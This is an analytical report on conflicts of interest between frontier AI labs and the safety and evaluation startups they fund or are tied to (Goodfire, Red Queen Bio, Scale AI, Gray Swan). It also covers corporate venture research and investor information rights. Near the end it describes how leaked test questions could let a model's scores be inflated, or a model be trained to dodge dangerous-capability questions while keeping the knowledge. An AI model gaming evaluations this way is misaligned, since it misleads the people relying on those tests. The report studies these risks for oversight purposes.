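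Something close to the second situation arose in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, and OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. The talks also covered a possible partnership, and in November OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors.

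At a price of $5 billion, a 0.352 per cent stake would have brought Anthropic $17.6 million, a trivial sum for the company. Menlo would have had a harder choice, because a sale at four times the February valuation would have been a good result for its Goodfire shares but would have given Anthropic's main rival a leading interpretability team. If Das was still a director, he would normally have had a vote on any offer, while his firm held at least $14 billion of Anthropic's shares.

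## Have lab-backed firms already tested their backers' models?

At least one lab-backed firm has tested its backer's model. In December 2025, OpenAI published an evaluation of GPT-5 that it had carried out with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity startup whose first funding round OpenAI had led. Two other companies come close. Scale AI tested models for Meta, but did so before Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in the company. Gray Swan AI looks for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, and one of its co-founders chairs the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, but no frontier lab is known to own part of Gray Swan. Goodfire is not an example so far, because its shareholder is Anthropic and its publicly known assignment inside a lab is at OpenAI.

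### Red Queen Bio's experiment with GPT-5

Red Queen Bio develops defences against biological threats that AI could make easier to create. OpenAI led its $15 million seed round in November 2025, joined by Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures (Seetharaman, *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons*, 2025). The size of OpenAI's stake is not public. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised the startup, wrote that Red Queen Bio works with frontier labs to identify emerging risks and design countermeasures. Red Queen Bio therefore needs good relations with labs for both its everyday work and its funding.

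The investment probably came from OpenAI itself rather than the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI's chief compliance officer and some of its directors reviewed and approved it, which an investment by the fund would not normally require. But the directors may have reviewed the deal because Sam Altman and Nicole Seligman, an OpenAI director, had both invested in Helix Nano, the drug developer that spun out Red Queen Bio, and were to receive shares in the new company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had an indirect stake worth less than $2,500.

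OpenAI said that none of the three took part in approving the investment. That statement does not cover who decided that OpenAI should publish an evaluation done with the startup. Publishing it could raise the value of Altman's and Seligman's holdings.

OpenAI published the results on 16 December, less than five weeks after the investment became public. Kwon told Seetharaman that Helix Nano had already worked with OpenAI on tests of AI's biological risks, so the experiments may have started before OpenAI owned any of Red Queen Bio. If so, OpenAI invested in an existing partner, which is less troubling than choosing a tester it already partly owned.

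The evaluation concerned molecular cloning, a routine procedure in which biologists use enzymes to insert a piece of DNA into a small ring that bacteria will copy. Bacteria take up the ring, a step called transformation, and grow into visible colonies that researchers can count. According to OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 had to find ways to get more successful colonies from a fixed amount of DNA. To limit the biosecurity risk, the researchers used a harmless system built around the gene for a protein that glows green.

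For the joining step, GPT-5 started from a commercial enzyme kit and proposed eight to ten variations in each of five rounds. Scientists ran them, compared the colony counts with the kit's normal result and put the best data into the next prompt. They tested 44 reactions in all and gave the model no guidance apart from clarifications. For transformation, GPT-5 proposed 13 protocols in a single round, and the scientists kept the best one.

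The improved procedure produced 79 times as many verified clones as the standard one. In the joining step, GPT-5 added two proteins, one that untangles loose strands of DNA and another that helps matching strands pair up. Together they made joining 2.6 times as efficient, and OpenAI knew of no earlier laboratory method that combined them. The best change to transformation was much simpler. Spinning the bacteria down in a centrifuge, removing half the liquid and mixing them up again before adding the DNA brought a 36-fold gain on its own.

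Most of the improvement thus came from concentrating the bacteria. OpenAI wrote in its introduction that GPT-5 "introduced a novel mechanism that improved cloning efficiency by 79x". Anyone who read only the introduction would think the new protein mechanism was about 30 times as effective as it was. OpenAI gave the separate figures further down, but an outside tester writing its own report might have worded the headline finding more carefully.

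OpenAI was otherwise candid about the work's limits. The first screens measured each reaction only once, and when the scientists retested the top eight, many did less well. They confirmed the final result in three independent experiments, and the joining method worked worse when they left out one or both of the new proteins. OpenAI also wrote that the gains were specific to its set-up and that it did not expect the new joining method to replace the standard one for most purposes. In Axios's *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), Miles Wang of OpenAI said the result was not a foundational breakthrough in molecular biology.

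Another laboratory could check much of this, because the procedure uses commercial enzymes and bacteria. It would be harder to check that GPT-5 arrived at the changes without human help, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's and Red Queen Bio's account of that.

It is also unclear which result OpenAI would have preferred. A large improvement is good publicity, since OpenAI wants scientists to use its models. But OpenAI said the work would also inform its biosecurity risk assessments, where a model's ability to improve laboratory procedures is a reason for concern. Red Queen Bio did not have to choose between pleasing its investor and reporting bad news, as it would if it found that a model OpenAI was about to release could help someone make a pathogen.

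Wang set up the test with Nikolai Eroshenko, Red Queen Bio's chief scientist, according to Axios. OpenAI published the write-up on its website, so this was a joint project and not the usual third-party evaluation. The write-up calls Red Queen Bio "a biosecurity start-up" and does not mention OpenAI's investment. Axios, to which OpenAI had given the story first, did not mention it either. It quoted Eroshenko as saying that GPT-5 had gone meaningfully beyond published research and shown some creativity. Readers could easily mistake this for an outsider's endorsement, although OpenAI was a shareholder in his company.

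Reuters had reported the investment a month earlier, but readers of the evaluation who didn't already know about it had to look it up. OpenAI could have disclosed it to them in one sentence.

### Scale AI after Meta's investment

Scale AI is best known for data labelling, which means organising people to write, sort and grade the examples that AI models learn from. In June 2025 Scale claimed to help refine the training data and test the performance of every leading language model, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). It also ran public leaderboards and safety tests.

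Meta became a small shareholder in Scale AI by joining its $1 billion Series F round in May 2024, and completed a far larger investment in June 2025. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) put the price of the second investment at around $15 billion in cash, while Reuters' *Meta finalizes $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI* (2025) put it at $14.3 billion. A Scale spokesperson confirmed the $14.3 billion figure and said that Meta would own 49 per cent of the company without voting power, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang confirms departure for Meta*. That price valued the whole company at about $29.2 billion.

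Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's lab working on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence). Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. *Meta Finalizes $14.8 Billion Scale AI Investment, Wang to Head Superintelligence Effort*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that Wang kept his seat on Scale's board. If so, Meta had more influence over Scale than its non-voting shares suggest, because a senior Meta employee could vote on Scale's board.

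Meta's percentage stake in Scale was about 140 times Anthropic's estimated stake in Goodfire. Meta also had far more money at risk, and would lose about $7 billion if Scale lost half its value. That gave Meta a reason to protect the reputation of Scale and its tests among customers. It is hard to say how strong that reason was, since Meta may have cared more about hiring Wang than about the business he left.

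Scale said the investment would help it strengthen its strategic partnerships. But *Meta Befriends Scale AI* reports that after the investment became public, Google and OpenAI, two of Scale's major customers, announced that they would look for other data-labelling providers. Particle.news reported that Google and Microsoft were moving away because they worried about sharing proprietary data. This account of their motives is second-hand, and customers also change suppliers over price or quality, but it is plausible because a lab's instructions to labellers can reveal what it is trying to teach its next model.

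The reported worry was that Meta would learn its rivals' secrets. No customer is reported to have left Scale because its tests might favour Meta, and the contracts in question were for labelling, not testing. Still, a lab that will not send its training tasks to a company half-owned by a competitor is unlikely to send it an unreleased model. A tester with such an owner can therefore lose access to other labs' unreleased models, even if its published tests are sound. A public leaderboard is less exposed to this risk, because anyone can test a released model without its maker's cooperation.

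The testing Fortune described took place before Meta bought its 49 per cent. Some of it may have come after May 2024, when Meta already held its small stake. A clearer example of a firm testing its part-owner's models would be a leaderboard or safety test that Scale ran after June 2025 and that included Meta's models.

### Zico Kolter's two roles

Gray Swan came out of research at Carnegie Mellon University into how AI systems fail under attack. It sells software that attacks models automatically and software that blocks dangerous behavior while a model is in use. It also runs Arena, a continuous competition in which more than 15,000 people try to break models' safeguards.

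*Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) announced the company's $40 million Series A in May 2026. The venture firms Wing and Madrona led the round, and the other named investors included Snowflake Ventures and Samsung Next, which are arms of technology companies that are not frontier labs. Link also wrote that 11 recent system cards cite Gray Swan, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. System cards are documents in which labs describe a new model and how they tested it.

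Gray Swan is tied to OpenAI through Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who co-founded Gray Swan and is its chief scientist. OpenAI appointed him to its board in August 2024 and disclosed in the announcement that he was then Gray Swan's chief technical adviser (OpenAI, 2024). Around that time, Kolter said that companies cannot do all their own auditing (The Bradford Era, 2024).

Kolter now chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that the committee would have an effective right of approval over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security. The agreement also bars the committee's chair from the for-profit company's board, so Kolter is a director only of the nonprofit that controls it. He still attends the company's board meetings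 and receives all the safety and security information its directors get, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before a final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quoted the testimony and noted that the details of when and why remain unknown.

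Unlike a lab's stake, Kolter's position gives someone at the testing firm authority over the lab. A lab with shares in Gray Swan might pressure it to soften a report, whereas Kolter can cite a damaging report as grounds to stop a release. OpenAI's influence over Gray Swan comes from being a customer that could take its business elsewhere. Kolter's tie would also be easier to end than a lab's stake, because he could leave either post or sell any shares he holds.

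But Kolter does have a conflict of interest. Founders normally own shares in their companies, and if he does, he gains when OpenAI buys more from Gray Swan. He may also have to judge evidence that Gray Swan helped to produce. In Arena, for example, attacks on OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded 3.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.0 per cent for the older GPT-4o, according to the security consultancy ControlPlane. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, when Kolter was already on the committee. If someone found a flaw that Gray Swan had missed, he would have to weigh the committee's interest in investigating it against the embarrassment to his company.

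Kolter's commercial interest could also make him tougher on OpenAI, because a committee that demands more testing before each release creates work for companies like Gray Swan. An outsider cannot predict whether this incentive or the one towards leniency would be stronger, or tell whether either has influenced him.

A recusal rule would normally deal with this conflict of interest. It might require Kolter to step aside when OpenAI decides whether to hire Gray Swan, or when the committee assesses Gray Swan's findings. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require conflict-of-interest policies, but OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its policy by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, a watchdog critical of the company. The same update lists six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, but does not include Kolter, despite his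 tie to Gray Swan.

OpenAI has published a recusal for another committee member, Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. He is an alignment researcher who also advises the US government's AI testing centre. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement, *Paul Christiano joins OpenAI Foundation Board*, says that in his government role he would recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. It names Kolter as the committee's chair but does not mention Gray Swan. Kolter may have a similar arrangement that OpenAI has not published.

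Kolter was the only AI researcher on OpenAI's board when he joined, according to The Bradford Era. If he had recused himself from decisions on every release that Gray Swan had tested, the directors would have made those decisions without their main technical expert. Christiano's appointment makes recusal more practical because the committee now has a second specialist.

### What rivals will accept

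Google and OpenAI moved away from Scale within days of Meta's investment becoming public. But Anthropic and Meta were still using Gray Swan in May 2026, 21 months after Kolter joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI also invited Goodfire to work inside the company, even though Anthropic had invested in Goodfire. Labs evidently tolerate some connections between their suppliers and their competitors.

The strength of each firm's tie to a lab may explain the difference. Meta bought almost half of Scale and hired its chief executive, while Anthropic probably owns well under 1 per cent of Goodfire and OpenAI is not known to own any of Gray Swan. The work also differed. Scale's customers sent it material they used to train their models, whereas a lab may be able to use a Gray Swan benchmark while revealing much less. Three cases are too few to tell which factor mattered more, but Scale's case does show that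 making Meta's shares non-voting was not enough to keep Scale's customers.

Whether a backer's rivals keep using a firm is better evidence that they trust it with their secrets than that it tests honestly. Anthropic can trust Gray Swan with confidential information without knowing whether it tests OpenAI's models as rigorously as Anthropic's. Similarly, Google's move away from Scale is evidence of what Google feared but doesn't show that Scale did anything wrong.

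No public evidence suggests that anyone altered a result in these cases. Such evidence would have to come from an earlier draft, an employee, or an independent tester who got a different answer on the same test. The 79-fold figure may well be right, and the generous description of it appeared in OpenAI's own write-up, so that description is not a sign that Red Queen Bio gave in to pressure. The Arena figures cannot reveal favouritism towards OpenAI because both models compared are OpenAI's. A better check would compare Gray Swan's results for several labs' models with results from a tester that has no tie to any of those labs.

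| Lab | Firm | Kind and size of tie | Test of the lab's models | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Red Queen Bio | Led the $15 million seed round; percentage not public. Altman and Seligman were also to receive shares | GPT-5 on a molecular cloning procedure, December 2025 | Public a month earlier, but absent from OpenAI's write-up |
| Meta | Scale AI | Small stake from May 2024; 49 per cent in non-voting shares for $14.3 billion in June 2025, when Scale's chief executive moved to Meta | Performance tests for Meta and other labs before the June 2025 deal | Scale confirmed the price, percentage and lack of votes |
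| OpenAI | Gray Swan | No known shareholding; its co-founder chairs OpenAI's safety committee | Attacks on models including o3-mini | OpenAI disclosed Kolter's role at Gray Swan in 2024, but not the details of its conflict policy |

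## Why do labs invest, and why do startups accept?

The labs publicly justify these investments by arguing that tools for understanding and containing AI have to improve as fast as AI itself. When Anthropic bought shares in Goodfire, Dario Amodei wrote in Goodfire's announcement that "our ability to understand these systems must keep pace", and he called interpretability a critical foundation for developing powerful AI responsibly. When OpenAI invested in Red Queen Bio, Jason Kwon told Seetharaman that OpenAI wanted to make the whole ecosystem more resilient and that more technology was one of the best ways to reduce risk. He added that OpenAI would consider backing other startups with similar aims.

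An outside company can do some of this work better than a lab. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, described universality, the idea that similar internal mechanisms emerge in different neural networks. If this is right, a firm that studies many companies' models can apply what it learns from one to the next and sell the resulting tools to every lab. Anthropic's researchers could hardly do the same, because Anthropic's rivals have no reason to give it access to their models' internals.

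That is a good argument for having a company like Goodfire, but a weaker one for Anthropic owning part of it. Anthropic has its own leading interpretability team, and methods already move between organisations without investment. Ho credited Lee Sharkey's group at Apollo Research with pioneering sparse autoencoders for language models. Anthropic then published papers showing that the technique worked on much larger models, and Sharkey later joined Goodfire.

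Daniela Amodei gave a more commercial reason for the Anthology Fund. In Anthropic's launch announcement, she said she hoped to speed up the development of "groundbreaking AI applications" and named healthcare, legal services, education and energy among the fields that interested her. She did not mention safety, although safety tooling was one of the fund's five areas. Anthropic wanted startups to build with its technology, and a startup that builds its product on Claude is likely to become a paying customer once its free credits run out.

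Corporate investors often have other motives too, though neither lab has cited them for these deals. One is hiring. According to Menlo Ventures, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Few people have that experience, and a shareholder has an easy reason to stay in touch with them. A lab may also want to buy the startup one day or improve its own reputation. Menlo called Anthropic's investment "a show of conviction" in Goodfire, but the investment also let Anthropic show, apparently at little cost, that it supports safety research outside the company.

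### What the startups get

The lab's money matters much more in some of these deals than in others. Anthropic reportedly supplied 2 per cent of Goodfire's Series A, an amount Goodfire could easily have raised elsewhere. OpenAI led Red Queen Bio's seed round, and lead investors usually put in a large part of the total. The Anthology Fund's credits help a company with three employees but make little difference to one with $50 million in the bank.

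A startup, especially an interpretability firm, may value access to a lab's models and advice from its researchers more than the cash. However, Goodfire has not said that Anthropic's investment came with any access to Claude.

A lab's name can also attract customers and later investors. Goodwin described Red Queen Bio as "Backed by OpenAI and other mission-aligned investors", naming only the best-known backer. Anthropic's name should be especially valuable to Goodfire, because Anthropic has the expertise to judge interpretability research, which most venture firms lack. Goodfire's valuation rose roughly fivefold in the ten months after Anthropic invested, but Goodfire also published new research in that time, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to Anthropic's name.

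### What research on corporate investors has found

Researchers have studied similar deals for decades as corporate venture capital, which usually means operating companies buying minority stakes in startups. Much of their evidence comes from the drug, electronics and software industries and predates 2010.

The best evidence that startups benefit comes from *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014), which studied 2,129 venture-backed companies that went public between 1980 and 2004. Of these, 462 had at least one corporate investor. After adjustment for differences such as size and research spending, the corporate-backed companies produced 26.9 per cent more patents than the others in the three years before going public and 44.9 per cent more in the four years from the listing onwards. Later patents also cited theirs 17.6 per cent more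 often for the earlier period and 13.2 per cent more often for the later one.

To test whether corporations had simply picked the more inventive startups, Chemmanur and colleagues matched each corporate-backed company with a similar one that had only independent investors, and found gaps of about 25 and 45 per cent. They also followed a larger group of startups, including many that never went public, from their first funding. Startups with and without corporate money began with similar patent output, but the corporate-backed ones produced more over the next five years. The researchers concluded that corporate backing probably helped, though they could not rule out that corporations were better at spotting promising companies.

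They offered two explanations. Startups did better when their technology was close to the corporate parent's business, which suggests that the parent's expertise was useful. Corporate investors also waited longer before giving up on a struggling startup. Both advantages would be useful in interpretability, a technical field whose research may take years to produce results. But Anthropic probably did not invest in Goodfire's next round, so Goodfire may not have gained a patient investor.

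Evidence that a corporate name attracts later investors is weaker. In *The performance effects of corporate venture capital*, Haslanger, Lehmann and Seitz (2022) combined 32 studies with 105,950 observations. They found that corporate investment was associated with better strategic results, such as more patent citations or new products, but found no significant link with financial results, such as later funding or the chance of going public. A frontier lab's name may still attract investors more than an average corporation's does. The study also found a positive effect in information technology but no evidence of one in healthcare, which is more encouraging for Goodfire than for Red Queen Bio.

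Investing companies seem to benefit too. Gary Dushnitsky and Michael Lenox compared companies that invested in startups with companies that did not. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication that interviewed Dushnitsky, the more a company invested, the more patents it later produced. The researchers thought a company needed strong research of its own to learn from the startups it backed, a condition Anthropic meets in interpretability.

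*When do firms undertake R&D by investing in new ventures?* (Dushnitsky and Lenox, 2005) also found that companies invest more in industries where intellectual property protection is weak. Dushnitsky attributed this to startups in those industries keeping their inventions secret, which may make buying shares the only way to see them. This motive is probably weaker with Goodfire, which publishes much of its research.

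Companies often turn to startups when their own research is going badly. Ma's *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* studied 381 corporate venture units that American public companies set up between 1980 and 2006. A large fall in a company's patent applications (one standard deviation) made it about 26 per cent more likely to start a unit that year. After investing, companies became more likely to cite their startups' patents, and they tended to stop making new investments once their own research recovered. Ma's explanation of why companies start investing fits frontier labs poorly, because they are not short of ideas. But the median unit lasted only about four years, so a startup that expects a lab to keep funding its growth is taking a risk.

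A company can learn even from an investment that loses money. In *From Failure to Innovation*, Zhang (2025) found that corporate investors cited the patents of their failed startups more often when those patents covered technology new to the investor. A lab could likewise gain from a safety startup's research even after its stake became worthless.

### When founders accept the risk

Founders know that a corporate investor may want their technology more than a financial return. *Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) examines when founders take the money anyway. The researchers followed 701 American technology startups through 4,077 funding rounds between 1979 and 2003, and interviewed founders and investors. Corporations took part in about a fifth of the rounds, and 55 per cent of the startups had a corporate investor at some point.

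Financial need had the largest effect on whether a startup had a corporate investor. The probability rose by 10 per cent when the startup was raising a sum one standard deviation above average, and by 4 per cent with an equivalent increase in its need for manufacturing. Founders were also more willing when they could protect themselves. The probability rose by 4 per cent when the round came one standard deviation later, when the technology was more mature, and by 2 per cent where trade secrecy worked well. Strong patent protection made no detectable difference, perhaps because a patent reveals the invention to competitors.

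One venture capitalist told Katila and colleagues that a startup should be strong and independent before it takes corporate money, or it "becomes a development arm for the corporation". Goodfire had already raised a seed round led by a venture firm when Anthropic bought its shares. By that reasoning, Red Queen Bio took a greater risk by accepting OpenAI as lead investor in its first round, although it already had a connection to OpenAI through its parent company, Helix Nano, which had worked with the lab.

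### What shares add to a grant or a contract

A lab and a startup can get most of what they want from each other without the lab owning shares. The table compares equity with research grants, model access agreements, and paid contracts. It shows what these arrangements can usually provide, because the terms of the labs' own deals are mostly private.

| Benefit | Who gains | Could an alternative provide it? |
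|---|---|---|
| Money for a research project | Startup | Yes, a grant or contract |
| Money to build a whole company | Startup | Rarely, but investors other than labs can |
| Credits, model access and advice | Startup | Yes, an access agreement or joint project |
| A well-known name | Startup | Largely, since a famous customer also impresses buyers |
| Better safety methods | Lab | Yes, published research, a licence or paid work |
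| Early sight of technology | Lab | Partly, within the agreed project |
| More use of its models | Lab | Yes, free credits |
| Hiring staff or buying the company | Lab | Yes, a lab can make an offer without owning shares |
| Influence over the startup's wider plans | Lab | Only a little |
| A share of the startup's growth in value | Lab | Not usually |

Several firms in these deals have already used alternatives to venture investment. OpenAI gave Goodfire access to work inside the company, though it was not a known shareholder. It had earlier explored buying Goodfire. Goodfire also helped the Arc Institute study Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and did not list the institute among its investors. Helix Nano's work on biological risk shows that OpenAI could get tests from a specialist before it invested in Red Queen Bio.

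Founders in other industries have also distinguished between commercial partners and investors. One told Katila and colleagues that her startup had a large deal with an established company that resold its product, but "we didn't give them a board seat, and we didn't let them invest". The researchers also found that startups that needed marketing help were no more likely to accept a corporate investor, and suggested that startups could get this help through revenue-sharing contracts instead.

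Investing can give a company influence that is hard to get through a contract. An executive at a chemical company told Katila and colleagues that investing let the company steer a startup's work "far beyond what is afforded us in typical R&D contracts". Such influence may help a startup develop a more useful chemical process, but if the startup tests its investor's models, it gives readers a reason to doubt the results.

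Anthropic may have bought shares in Goodfire instead of giving it a grant because Goodfire was already raising a round, and joining one is easier than designing a grant for a for-profit company. Financial return does not explain the choice, since the stake is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. A grant of the same amount would have given Goodfire as much cash without slightly diluting its other owners.

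Equity has an advantage over contracts and grants as a way to pay for safety work, because a shareholder who dislikes a report cannot ask for its money back. A customer can decline to renew a contract, and a funder can refuse the next grant. A tester that has raised several years of cash can therefore afford to lose a lab's business. However, the investor need not be a lab to provide this protection, and Goodfire appears to have raised nearly all of its money from other investors.

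A lab's equity investment is easiest to justify when a startup cannot raise enough money elsewhere. That may be true in biosecurity, where the public benefits from defences that few customers will pay for. Red Queen Bio did attract three other investors, but they might not have joined if OpenAI had not led the round. Even in biosecurity, a lab willing to give up a say in the company and any profit could instead offer a multi-year grant with no votes or information rights.

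### When the product is a judgement

The research on corporate investors applies most directly to safety startups that sell tools. If Goodfire builds a better method for finding the cause of a model's mistakes, Anthropic can use it and Goodfire can sell it, so both want it to work, just as a drug company and the biotechnology startup it backs want their drug to work. Findings from software and electronics are a reasonable guide here. However, AI moves faster, and Chemmanur and colleagues drew their main results from companies successful enough to go public.

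The comparison fails when the startup's product is an assessment of its investor's model. Anthropic benefits from an accurate interpretability tool, but it might benefit more, at least for a while, from a lenient report on Claude than from an accurate one. Patents, new products and share prices cannot show whether a tester has become more lenient, because a startup could produce 45 per cent more patents with a lab's help and also write more lenient reports about that lab.

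Some advantages of corporate backing may even be drawbacks for a tester. Chemmanur and colleagues found that startups were more inventive when their technology was close to their investor's, but a tester that works closely with a lab may come to share its assumptions about which risks matter. The protections founders rely on also suit testers poorly. Waiting until a later round to accept corporate investment makes an invention harder to copy, but it does not stop an investor from objecting to a finding. Trade secrecy hides a method from competitors, but also from the outsiders who would need to check the tester's work.

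## What can a lab learn from a startup it has invested in?

What a lab learns as a shareholder depends mainly on the contract it signs when it buys the shares. Goodfire's contract with its investors is not public, so the best guide is the template that American venture lawyers usually start from, which the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade body for venture investors, publishes. The law firm Nixon Peabody notes that many provisions in actual deals follow this template.

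The current version is NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025), revised in October 2025. Goodfire raised its Series A six months before that revision, so any template it used then was an older version. But investors often sign a new version of the agreement when a company raises more money, and Goodfire raised its Series B in February 2026.

### What the model contract gives investors

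The model contract gives most information rights to "major investors", who hold at least a minimum number of shares. The contract leaves that number blank for the parties to negotiate. According to Morrison Foerster's *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets*, smaller investors typically get no information rights.

A major investor receives annual accounts within 180 days of the year's end and quarterly accounts within 45 days of the quarter's end, and some contracts also require monthly accounts. It also receives a budget and business plan for the year ahead. An evaluator's business plan could show which labs the company expects to pay it and what it plans to test.

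Major investors can also visit the company, examine its books and question its officers. But the company can withhold anything it reasonably considers a trade secret or confidential, and unpublished test questions would surely qualify.

Board papers can be more revealing, and an optional clause lets a named investor send a board observer, who receives them. The startup may exclude the observer to protect trade secrets, to avoid competitive harm, or when the discussion is solely about a subject on which the investor may have a conflict of interest. If a lab had an observer at a startup that tested the lab's models, the board could ask the observer to leave while it discussed the results. It would not have to, though, and founders may hesitate to exclude an important backer. Older contracts may protect the startup less, because Nixon Peabody lists broader grounds for excluding observers among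 the October 2025 changes.

The contract can also deny information to competitors, so it matters whether a lab counts as a competitor of a safety startup. The template has a blank for a description of the startup's business, and anyone in the same business counts as a competitor. Anthropic has its own interpretability team, so it would probably be a competitor if Goodfire described its business as "interpretability research", but probably not if Goodfire described it as "selling interpretability tools".

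A venture firm does not count as a competitor if it owns less than 20 per cent of every competing company and cannot appoint any of their directors. Menlo owns nearly 1.5 per cent of Anthropic and apparently has no right to a board seat there. Menlo could therefore receive Goodfire's accounts even if the same contract kept them from Anthropic.

The confidentiality clause requires investors to keep a company's confidential information private and use it only to monitor their investment or make decisions about it. Under this clause, Anthropic's researchers could not use Goodfire's unpublished plans to guide their own work. But a breach would be hard to prove, because the clause exempts anything the investor developed independently, and a lab working on the same problems could often truthfully say that it had already had a similar idea.

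An investor may also pass information to its own partners and affiliates in the ordinary course of business, as long as it tells them to keep it confidential. If OpenAI is the only limited partner in the second OpenAI Startup Fund, as Everything Startups reported, the standard wording would let the fund give OpenAI a startup's accounts and budget. Menlo supplied the Anthology Fund's capital, so Anthropic may not legally be a partner. In that case Menlo would be less free to share Goodfire's documents with Anthropic, although the clause also lets investors consult outside advisers about monitoring an investment.

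### A $1 million holder in a $50 million round

Anthropic reportedly supplied $1 million of Goodfire's $50 million Series A. Suppose Goodfire was worth $250 million after the round and had 25 million shares (an invented number, for illustration), priced at $10 each. Anthropic's money would have bought 100,000 shares, or 0.4 per cent of the company. Anthropic would have just qualified as a major investor if the contract required 100,000 shares, but would have fallen far short if it required 500,000, worth $5 million.

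The table shows what Anthropic would have received in each case under the October 2025 template. A side letter, a separate agreement between a company and one investor, could add any of the missing rights.

| Information | With 100,000 shares, if the threshold is 100,000 | With 100,000 shares, if the threshold is 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares of each class | Every quarter | On request, at most once a quarter |
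| Annual and quarterly accounts | Yes, unless the contract excludes it as a competitor | Only by side letter |
| Budget and business plan | Yes, with the same exception | Only by side letter |
| Inspection of books and talks with officers | Yes, except for trade secrets and confidential material | Only by side letter |
| Price and terms of the next share issue | Yes, with a right to buy part of it | Only by side letter |
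| Board papers | Only if the contract or a side letter grants an observer seat | Only if the contract or a side letter grants an observer seat |

The higher threshold seems more likely for a $50 million round, since it exists to spare the company from reporting to every small shareholder. But NVCA notes that companies sometimes set the threshold for financial information at the size of the smallest venture investor's holding. If the threshold was high and Anthropic had no side letter, it would have had a right to little more than the share count.

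The template is written for a startup registered in Delaware, where shareholders also have a legal right to inspect a company's books for a proper purpose. Under the template, investors give up this right until the company goes public. But *Confidentiality Is Key in Stockholder Information Rights*, an article from the law firm Stradley Ronon, says investors don't typically agree to that, though it may predate the latest template. A small shareholder may therefore still be able to see the records.

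An optional contract clause could matter to even the smallest investor. It requires a startup that begins to consider a sale to share the draft terms with a lawyer who represents the investors, and with that lawyer's clients. If Goodfire's contract included this clause, Anthropic might have seen the terms of any offer OpenAI made when it explored buying Goodfire in 2026.

Anthropic probably had more bargaining power than its $1 million investment alone would give it, because its name was valuable to Goodfire. It could have asked for a side letter, though neither company has said that Anthropic did. Goodfire's founders could also tell Anthropic more than any contract required.

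### What cloud companies obtained from AI labs

Some strategic investors have obtained much more than accounts and budgets. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, used its legal powers to demand documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) presents the results, based on information up to September 2024. Many passages are redacted, so readers often can't tell which company obtained which right.

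At least one partnership contract required the AI lab to give its investor financial and performance information. One cloud company saw weekly revenue trends and updates on the lab's customers. At least one partnership entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions.

Several of the partnerships also gave the cloud companies access to the labs' models, training methods or source code. At least one included an exchange of employees, whom a company involved called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. All three cloud companies develop models that may compete with those of the labs they invested in.

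These investors did not necessarily need votes or board seats to stay informed. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, according to press reports that the FTC staff cite. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, but a company spokesperson said it would keep receiving information from OpenAI.

A lab that buys a few shares in a safety startup has much less leverage than the cloud companies had over the labs. The smallest investment the FTC examined, Google's $2.55 billion, was about 2,550 times what Anthropic reportedly put into Goodfire. The cloud companies also supplied computing power that the labs could not easily do without, and they probably got much of their information through those commercial arrangements rather than through their rights as shareholders. The FTC's findings are therefore better evidence of what a powerful strategic investor can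 demand than of what Anthropic received from Goodfire. But OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated the cloud companies' investments from the startup's side, so both know what an investor can ask for.

### What an evaluator has to keep secret

Like other startups, an evaluator has to worry that an investor will copy its product, but it also has to worry about leaks that would make its tests less accurate or drive away clients.

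A startup's unreleased test questions are the most obvious secret a lab could learn. Training a model on them can raise the model's score without making it more capable, because the model may memorise the answers. If the test measures dangerous knowledge, the lab would prefer a low score, and could train the model to refuse those questions while still answering similar ones. Questions about subjects such as cyberattacks can themselves be dangerous if they reach the wrong people.

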